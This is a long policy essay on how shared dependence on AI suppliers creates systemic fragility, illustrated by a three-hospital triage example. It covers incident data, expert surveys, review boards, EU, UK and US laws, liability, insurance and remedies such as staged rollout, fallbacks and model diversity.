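*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the incident databases it used rarely include harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, because they treat an incident as a single event. Deskilling is hard to record this way because it has no single date. Harms spread across many places can be just as hard to find, because a model that misses the same kind of cancer at every clinic that uses it may cause only one or two deaths at each.

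Even recorded incidents often lack the details that would reveal a common cause. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found little information about severity or root causes, and no version numbers. Similar incidents can also have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes two accidents with the same driverless vehicle and similar harm, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Conversely, two incidents that look unrelated may come from the same model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked each of 1,901 incidents to the system's provider and deployer, but not to the supplier of a component such as a general-purpose model. Adding those suppliers didn't change its findings about what companies disclose to investors, but a search for shared dependence would have to include them.

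The number of reported AI incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. If reported incidents doubled while use tripled, and people reported incidents as readily as before, harm per use would have fallen by a third.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors, but the data in their test case are rough. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their estimate rose from 2 conversations in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, largely because a few entries summarised many conversations at once. They therefore use such databases mainly to estimate the minimum amount of harm. Legal requirements to report incidents may fill some of the gaps in the data.

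### What experts can add

Where there are few records, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

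Several of the risks that experts rated highly concern whole systems. One was competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to release AI too quickly. On average, experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations carried on as usual, and 7% if they took pragmatic precautions. Even with precautions, the estimate stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, including multi-agent risks such as cascades among AI systems.

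Overreliance ranked 20th in severity but 8th among the risks that most concerned experts. One reason may be that all the experts could choose their top three concerns, while only those with relevant knowledge rated severity. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Their overreliance category is broad and includes emotional dependence on chatbots as well as unchecked errors. None of the 24 categories is about many organisations depending on one supplier, so the study has no single rating for the kind of fragility in the hospital example.

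The study also counted harm as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. One participant noted that a million software engineers losing salaries of $100,000 for a year would reach the financial threshold, even if society as a whole were better off. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest severity level that applied to any type of harm.

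Experts on a large panel can still make errors in the same direction. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. They also read many of the same papers. Nobody has measured how correlated their errors are, but if the correlation were only 0.1, the 272 experts would provide about as much information as ten independent ones, by the same formula that applies to AI models.

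The experts' reasons may be more useful than their percentages. One warned about fragile AI components in national infrastructure "without fallback mechanisms", and an inspector can look for such components. The panel also judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors, so those are reasonable places to hold the first drills. But no one can learn from a survey whether a particular hospital and water company share a data centre.

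Experts can help trace slow harms. In a smaller assessment, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reviewed existing research and interviewed six people, two each about farming, oil and gas, and waste management. They trace harm from underlying conditions, such as concentrated power, through amplifying mechanisms to the eventual damage.

One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper, so people do more of it. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements. Growth in its business may explain much of the increase, but anyone who checked only energy use per task would have missed it. Schön and colleagues stress that their interviews illustrate the framework and don't show how common these harms are.

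### Settling the cause after a failure

Investigators can learn from a failure by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. To find fragility, they have to ask this about the weakness as well as the trigger. They would ask whether the triage tool would have stopped without the faulty update, and also whether all three hospitals would have closed if they had used different tools. An investigator who considers only the update will recommend more careful updates and leave the hospitals dependent on the same tool.

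Failures often have no single cause. Microsoft's outage involved a defective update, missing servers and unusually heavy traffic. If each was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the outage. It then makes more sense to ask which would be easiest to remove and which could contribute to other failures.

To find a pattern across many organisations, investigators need to compare groups. Suppose 3 in 1,000 rushed patches break something, compared with 1 in 1,000 properly tested ones. Proper testing would then have prevented about 20 of every 30 failures after rushed patches, though nobody could say which 20. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of patches were otherwise similar. If organisations rush the most complicated patches, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of rushing.

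Aviation is the usual model for such investigations. Investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer look for causes in order to prevent another accident, and leave legal blame to the courts. The results are supposed to be public, but final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules, according to an executive at the airline association IATA cited in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026).

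### The vacant review board

The United States had a body of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It began work in 2022 and was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes (Rosenzweig, 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). In its last completed review, in April 2024, the board concluded that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let a group linked to China break into senior officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone networks, and the seats have been empty since.

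Institutions have therefore largely investigated themselves. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes the response to the outages of November 2026. The FAA investigated its ground stop with its contractor, L3Harris. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the NSA issued a brief statement. No federal agency had published an account that examined the failures together.

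These internal investigations are still valuable, because outsiders could hardly have found the defect in Microsoft's servers. But an organisation may describe a failure accurately and leave out what connects it to failures elsewhere. The NSA attributed its outage to routine maintenance, while the director of national intelligence traced it to work on the PHP flaws. Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is maintenance, but only the director's suggests that other organisations might have the same problem.

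A fully staffed board might not have settled the matter either. It could not demand evidence, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA could assign it a case. Its charter covered harmful events with or without an attacker, but none of its three reviews concerned an accidental outage. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it had no way to prevent conflicts of interest.

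Members of Congress have proposed two successors. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with the power to demand evidence. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bill for a board within CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Markey's board looks better suited to finding shared dependence because it could demand customer lists and data-centre contracts, which companies are unlikely to volunteer. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

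## Who is responsible for reducing the fragility, and by what rules?

If three hospitals closed on the same morning because they shared a triage tool, a review board with full investigative powers could prove the cause, but it couldn't make anyone reduce the dependence on that tool. Even if each hospital follows every rule about its own patients and the supplier follows every rule about its own software, the whole city can still depend on one tool.

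The hospitals have little reason to fix this themselves. Suppose each can pay for a manual fallback that works 90% of the time when the tool is down. With the earlier figures, where the tool is down on 1% of days and one, two or three closures cost 1, 4 or 100, the city's expected harm falls as more hospitals do so:

| Hospitals with a manual fallback | City's expected daily harm | Harm removed by the latest one |
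|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | |
| One | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Two | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Three | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The first hospital to act removes 0.86 units of harm a day. Only 0.009 of those units are harm to itself, from its own closure (1 unit on 0.9% of days). It therefore pays the full cost for about 1% of the benefit, and it would do better still if a neighbour acted first. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) similarly argues that organisations that build AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards, because they don't bear the costs of diffuse harm to society.

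### What frontier AI laws count as a danger

The newest AI laws mainly bind the companies that train the most capable models. Two hypothetical cases help show what these laws cover. In the first, a model that many hospitals' triage tools rely on goes offline for two days, and 60 patients die. In the second, nurses across a country slowly lose the ability to triage without such tools.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models too, and the criterion that comes closest to counting who depends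 on a model is whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it.

The outage fits this definition badly. It was deadly because the model was so widely used, but a power cut or a routing error doesn't stem from the model's capabilities. Lost skill fits better, because nurses stop practising a skill when a model is capable enough to do the work. The Act's preamble mentions disruptions of critical sectors, so a regulator could argue that both cases count.

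The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, makes this less likely. Developers who use it must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they first judge for themselves what qualifies.

The Act's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap. An outage that leads to a death qualifies, but a disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is "serious and irreversible", a condition most blackouts don't meet because engineers can reverse them.

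A separate part of the Act covers high-risk products, including emergency triage systems. Its requirements include robustness and oversight by people who know about the tendency to trust a machine too much. These duties are useful, but they apply to one product at a time, so they would not stop three hospitals from using the same compliant tool.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the Act for sometimes tracing systemic risk only to the capabilities of frontier models. It proposes four levels of analysis: a single model, several models together, a model joined to a platform, and a model built into an institution. Most of the Act's duties for frontier developers belong to the first level, but the hospital example belongs mainly to the fourth.

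American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

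Sixty deaths would pass the numerical threshold, but the model only stopped and did none of these things. The lost skill doesn't qualify either, partly because it isn't a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's definition closely, so the answers are the same there. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor who checks a developer against such a law has no particular reason to ask how many hospitals rely on its model.

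There is a reasonable case for this narrow scope. A developer can test whether its model helps people build weapons, but it can't tell whether a hospital has stopped training its nurses. A law that made developers answer for every form of dependence would be vague and hard to enforce. But the narrow scope is acceptable only if other rules cover dependence.

### Rules written for dependence

Finance has the most developed rules of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to assess their reliance on technology suppliers, report incidents, test their systems and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. It also lets European regulators oversee suppliers directly if many institutions depend on them and alternatives are scarce. These rules are needed because outside suppliers cause about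 a third of technology failures at the firms DORA covers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

Regulators have designated 19 suppliers as critical, and none is a specialist AI developer. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A bank that reaches a model through a designated cloud business, such as Amazon's, may therefore buy from a supplier that regulators oversee and still depend on a model company that nobody oversees.

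The overseers' powers are also limited. They can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If it ignores a recommendation, the overseers can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the service. That threat is least credible when the service has no good substitute, which is also what makes a supplier critical. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers doubt how much control the EU will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

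Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any suppliers until July 2026, when it named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added five more companies on 17 November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Designated suppliers must test how they would cope with disruption, assess themselves, and report incidents to regulators and affected firms (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*).

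None of the nine is a specialist AI developer either. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the government must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December, the government had done so only for cloud providers. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to financial firms.

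Both regimes leave banks responsible for their own suppliers. That preserves a bank's incentive to keep a fallback, but much of the work still happens one bank at a time.

Outside finance, the EU has two broader laws. The NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy and water companies, and others to plan for backups, crises and the security of their suppliers. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to identify essential organisations and examine how sectors depend on one another. Together they come close to requiring the preparation that the hospital in the example needs, whatever causes the failure. But they don't specify how long an emergency department must be able to work without a model, and national authorities differ in how strictly they check compliance.

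In the United States, the rules vary by sector. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, requires participating hospitals to run at least two emergency exercises a year, one of which should normally involve the wider community. Working for a day without a shared triage tool would be a suitable exercise, but the rule doesn't require it. The American government and six allied countries have also published guidance on how operators of infrastructure such as power plants should use AI, including by planning fail-safes, according to Utility Dive, but it isn't binding.

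Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US government to treat the AI sector as critical infrastructure. ARI (2026) judges the sector against the government's criteria, which include whether a disruption would be debilitating and whether existing rules manage risks across the whole sector. Designation would bring federal help and a forum for coordination, but the forum would not give companies any new duty to keep services running. Someone would also have to choose a lead agency, and SC Media notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

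### Stress tests that regulators have agreed to run

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI is deepening connections between financial firms through "common technologies and providers". Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank has decided to include a scenario about the most advanced AI models in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services. In October 2026, an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. The authorities planned a December rehearsal of their own response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

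These exercises mostly concern attacks and outages. By October, the Bank had not decided to run a separate test of whether AI trading agents would all sell at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) says that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the scenario in the Bank's next system-wide test, a kind of test it has used only twice. A system-wide test is better for studying herding than a test of individual banks because it tracks how each institution's response affects the others.

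### Why lawsuits handle shared causes badly

Negligence law could in principle make organisations pay for the fragility they create. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the harm. The law works reasonably well when a hospital has no plan for coping without its computers and one of its patients dies as a result.

It works less well when several organisations contribute. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In the three-hospital example, if any one hospital had stayed open, the harm would have been 4 units instead of 100. By this test, each hospital caused 96 units of harm, and the three shares add up to 288. If thirty hospitals in a city had acted the same way, one more open department might have made almost no difference, so by the same test none of them would have caused much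 harm.

Courts have ways around such puzzles. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because the women couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. But judges are wary of extending liability when a single failure harms very many people. During the 1977 New York City blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on dark stairs in his building. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the electricity company owed him no duty there, even though it had been grossly negligent, because his landlord was the customer for the stair lighting. The court wanted to keep the company's liability manageable.

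A patient harmed by overcrowding at the local hospital after a neighbouring hospital's tool failed could face the same objection. Businesses have a further problem, since courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. In an English case of 1973, workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 profit it lost on four further batches.

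Customers can sue a supplier under their contract, but contracts usually limit what the supplier must pay. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at under $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which such a cap might not apply.

New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make it easier to sue the makers of software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The rules compensate only individuals, so they don't help a business that lost income. They also offer little to a patient harmed because a nurse had forgotten how to triage, since the nurse lost the skill through years of missed practice and the AI tool may have had no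 defect.

### Why insurers limit losses that arrive together

An insurer can cover fires cheaply because few of its customers have one in the same year. Suppose it has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of an outage that costs $1 million. If the outages are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will rarely get more than 130. If all the clients rely on the same AI provider and lose service together, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other.

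The fair price of the risk is $10,000 per client in both cases, but the insurer must also have enough capital for a bad year. Beyond the expected claims, it needs about $30 million if outages are independent and $9.9 billion if clients share a provider. If capital costs 8% a year, the premium comes to about $10,200 per client in the first case and $89,200 in the second. Few clients would pay nearly nine times as much, so insurers cap their payments or exclude such events.

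Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has let insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

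Insurers could still help by finding out how many of their clients depend on the same provider, which they have a commercial reason to do because a single failure could bring 10,000 claims at once. They could also offer lower premiums to clients with a tested fallback. Governments could cover the most extreme losses, as the US government has done for terrorism since 2002, but cheap public cover would weaken the incentive to avoid a common provider. Charging providers a premium that rises with their number of essential customers would preserve that incentive.

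### What different remedies achieve

The table uses the hospital example for a rough comparison, starting from a shared tool with no fallback and adding one remedy at a time. The closure costs and outage rates come from the earlier example, and the other assumptions are invented.

| Remedy | Expected daily harm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The tool is down on 1% of days |
| Staged rollout | 0.26 | Faulty updates cause three quarters of outages and now reach only one hospital |
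| Standby tool from another supplier | 0.10 | The standby fails in a tenth of outages, at all three hospitals |
| A different tool at one hospital | 0.08 | That tool is down on 2% of days |
| Manual triage at every hospital | 0.005 | Each hospital copes 90% of the time, independently |

Staged rollout, in which a supplier sends each update to a few customers first, is probably the least burdensome measure. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both moved towards it after their own failures, which suggests that engineers who had studied the causes thought it worth the delay. It can't catch every fault. Microsoft's July 2026 update ran for more than three months before conditions arose that exposed its defect. Staged rollout is also riskier when attackers are exploiting a security flaw, because the last customers to receive the fix stay exposed for longest. For AI models, suppliers could let customers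 keep an older version for a few months, so that a hospital, for example, can test the new one on past cases before relying on it.

Companies and governments like the ability to switch suppliers because it also encourages competition. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers and, from January 2027, bans charges for doing so. In Britain, the trade association techUK argues for more choice of AI and cloud suppliers in finance, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). The payments company Form3 goes further by running its service on several clouds at once, so it doesn't have to switch during a crisis. This requires duplicate systems and staff who understand each cloud.

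A plan to switch suppliers that would work for one customer can also fail when many switch at once. Suppose Anthropic, which receives an estimated 40% of business spending on language models, went offline. If spending reflects use, and the other suppliers could handle 20% more work than usual, they could take on 12 of those 40 percentage points, leaving 70% of Anthropic's work without a supplier. Essential services might therefore need reserved capacity, much as telephone networks give priority to emergency calls.

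Limits on concentration would address the cause more directly. EU banks generally may not have an exposure to one borrower above 25% of their core capital, but no comparable ceiling applies to their reliance on one technology supplier. Supervisors rely on persuasion instead. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes how this works for the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had also drafted a decision to name Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under its competition rules. Those rules restrict what a dominant company may do but don't limit its size. A hard ceiling would push some customers towards smaller suppliers with fewer engineers and possibly more outages, and no one has tested whether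 reducing concentration is worth that risk for AI.

### When does requiring different models help?

A regulator could go further and require organisations to use different models. One objection is that some would have to use a worse one. Suppose the better of two diagnostic models misses 5% of cancers and the other misses 8%. In a country with 10,000 cases a year, requiring the weaker model for half of them would raise the number of missed cancers from 500 to 650.

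The requirement would make failures smaller in return for those 150 missed cancers, but it might also make them more frequent. If each model has the same chance of a faulty update, two models would produce failures half as large but twice as frequent, so the average number of victims wouldn't change. The requirement helps only if one large failure does more damage than two half-sized ones, as with emergency departments, or if a disagreement between the models reveals a fault sooner. For a routine service where harm is proportional to the number of victims, regulators should let everyone use the best model.

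Different models also have to make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people found the same parts of the problem hard. Language models have correlated errors too, so a rule that merely counted suppliers could force some people to use a weaker model and give little protection. A better rule would require evidence that the two models miss different patients. Combining models avoids using a weak one alone, but everyone would then depend on the same combination.

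### Manual capacity and who pays for it

Manual capacity does best in the table, largely because of the assumption that the hospitals don't all lose the skill at the same time. Maintaining it costs little compared with running a hospital. Thirty nurses each practising for four hours a month would spend 1,440 hours a year, or about four fifths of a full-time job. Regulators already make airlines pay for similar practice for their pilots. Hospitals would have to measure whether the sessions work, because the evidence on doctors is unclear.

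Securing a second or third hospital adds much less benefit than securing the first, so a city with a limited budget should secure one hospital properly rather than spread the money equally over three. Because the hospital that keeps the fallback serves everyone, its neighbours or the taxpayer should help pay for the fallback.

Finland finances emergency stockpiles partly through a levy on energy, which spreads the cost over the people who benefit. A similar levy on AI services could pay for spare staff and joint drills. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). That money would cover supervision but not fallbacks at the organisations that depend on those suppliers.

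AI companies may also contribute voluntarily. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". When the foundation first announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, the money was also meant to cover medical research. Even a fraction of it would pay for many drills. But a donor chooses what to fund, and one connected to an AI supplier has little reason to start with projects that help customers manage without AI.

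Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment recommend acting now, before AI becomes so embedded in critical infrastructure that changing course is prohibitively expensive. They want federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to apply established practices for introducing risky technology. They argue that investment in AI is currently strong enough to cover the extra cost of resilience.

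The argument for acting early is sound if later changes are much more expensive. Suppose a water company would pay five times as much to add a manual override to a new control system afterwards as to design it in from the start. Designing it in is cheaper on average if the company is more than 20% likely to need it eventually. The case is stronger if an outage could happen before the company adds the override. For a tool that staff can remove in an afternoon, waiting for better evidence has little downside.

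### Do precautions cost lives?

On most days, money spent on a fallback would do more good elsewhere. A hospital that keeps a spare triage nurse, for example, may have to close a clinic. For many services that is reason enough to go without a fallback, but not where people can't wait and neighbouring services might stop at the same time.

Delaying an AI system to prevent fragility can cause more deaths than the fragility would. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers if it postponed AI support for a year to prepare a fallback. Doctors would find many of these cancers later, and some would never have caused harm, but others would become harder to treat.

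Most of the remedies don't require delaying adoption. A health service can introduce the system at once, keep its radiologists in practice and postpone only the staff cuts, which gives up part of the saving but keeps the medical benefit. Delay makes sense mainly when the old method can't be restored, for example because a hospital would have to demolish the equipment to make room.

### Rules can make everyone alike

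Regulation can also create the uniformity it is meant to prevent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, rules on bank capital relied on the judgements of a few credit-rating agencies. A bank needed less capital for highly rated investments, so many banks, while following the rules, bought the same kinds of mortgage securities. The agencies turned out to have overrated these securities.

AI rules could do the same. If a health ministry approves only one triage tool, hospitals will buy that one. A demanding approval process also has fixed costs, which a large supplier can spread over more customers than a small one. A designation as "critical" might even look like a mark of quality, although the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that it isn't the same as authorisation.

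Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, they could require every emergency department to keep triage waits under 15 minutes during a 24-hour outage, and test the departments together. Of three hospitals, one might train its nurses, another might keep its old tool, and the third might buy a backup system. A fault in one of these arrangements would close one department and leave the other two open.
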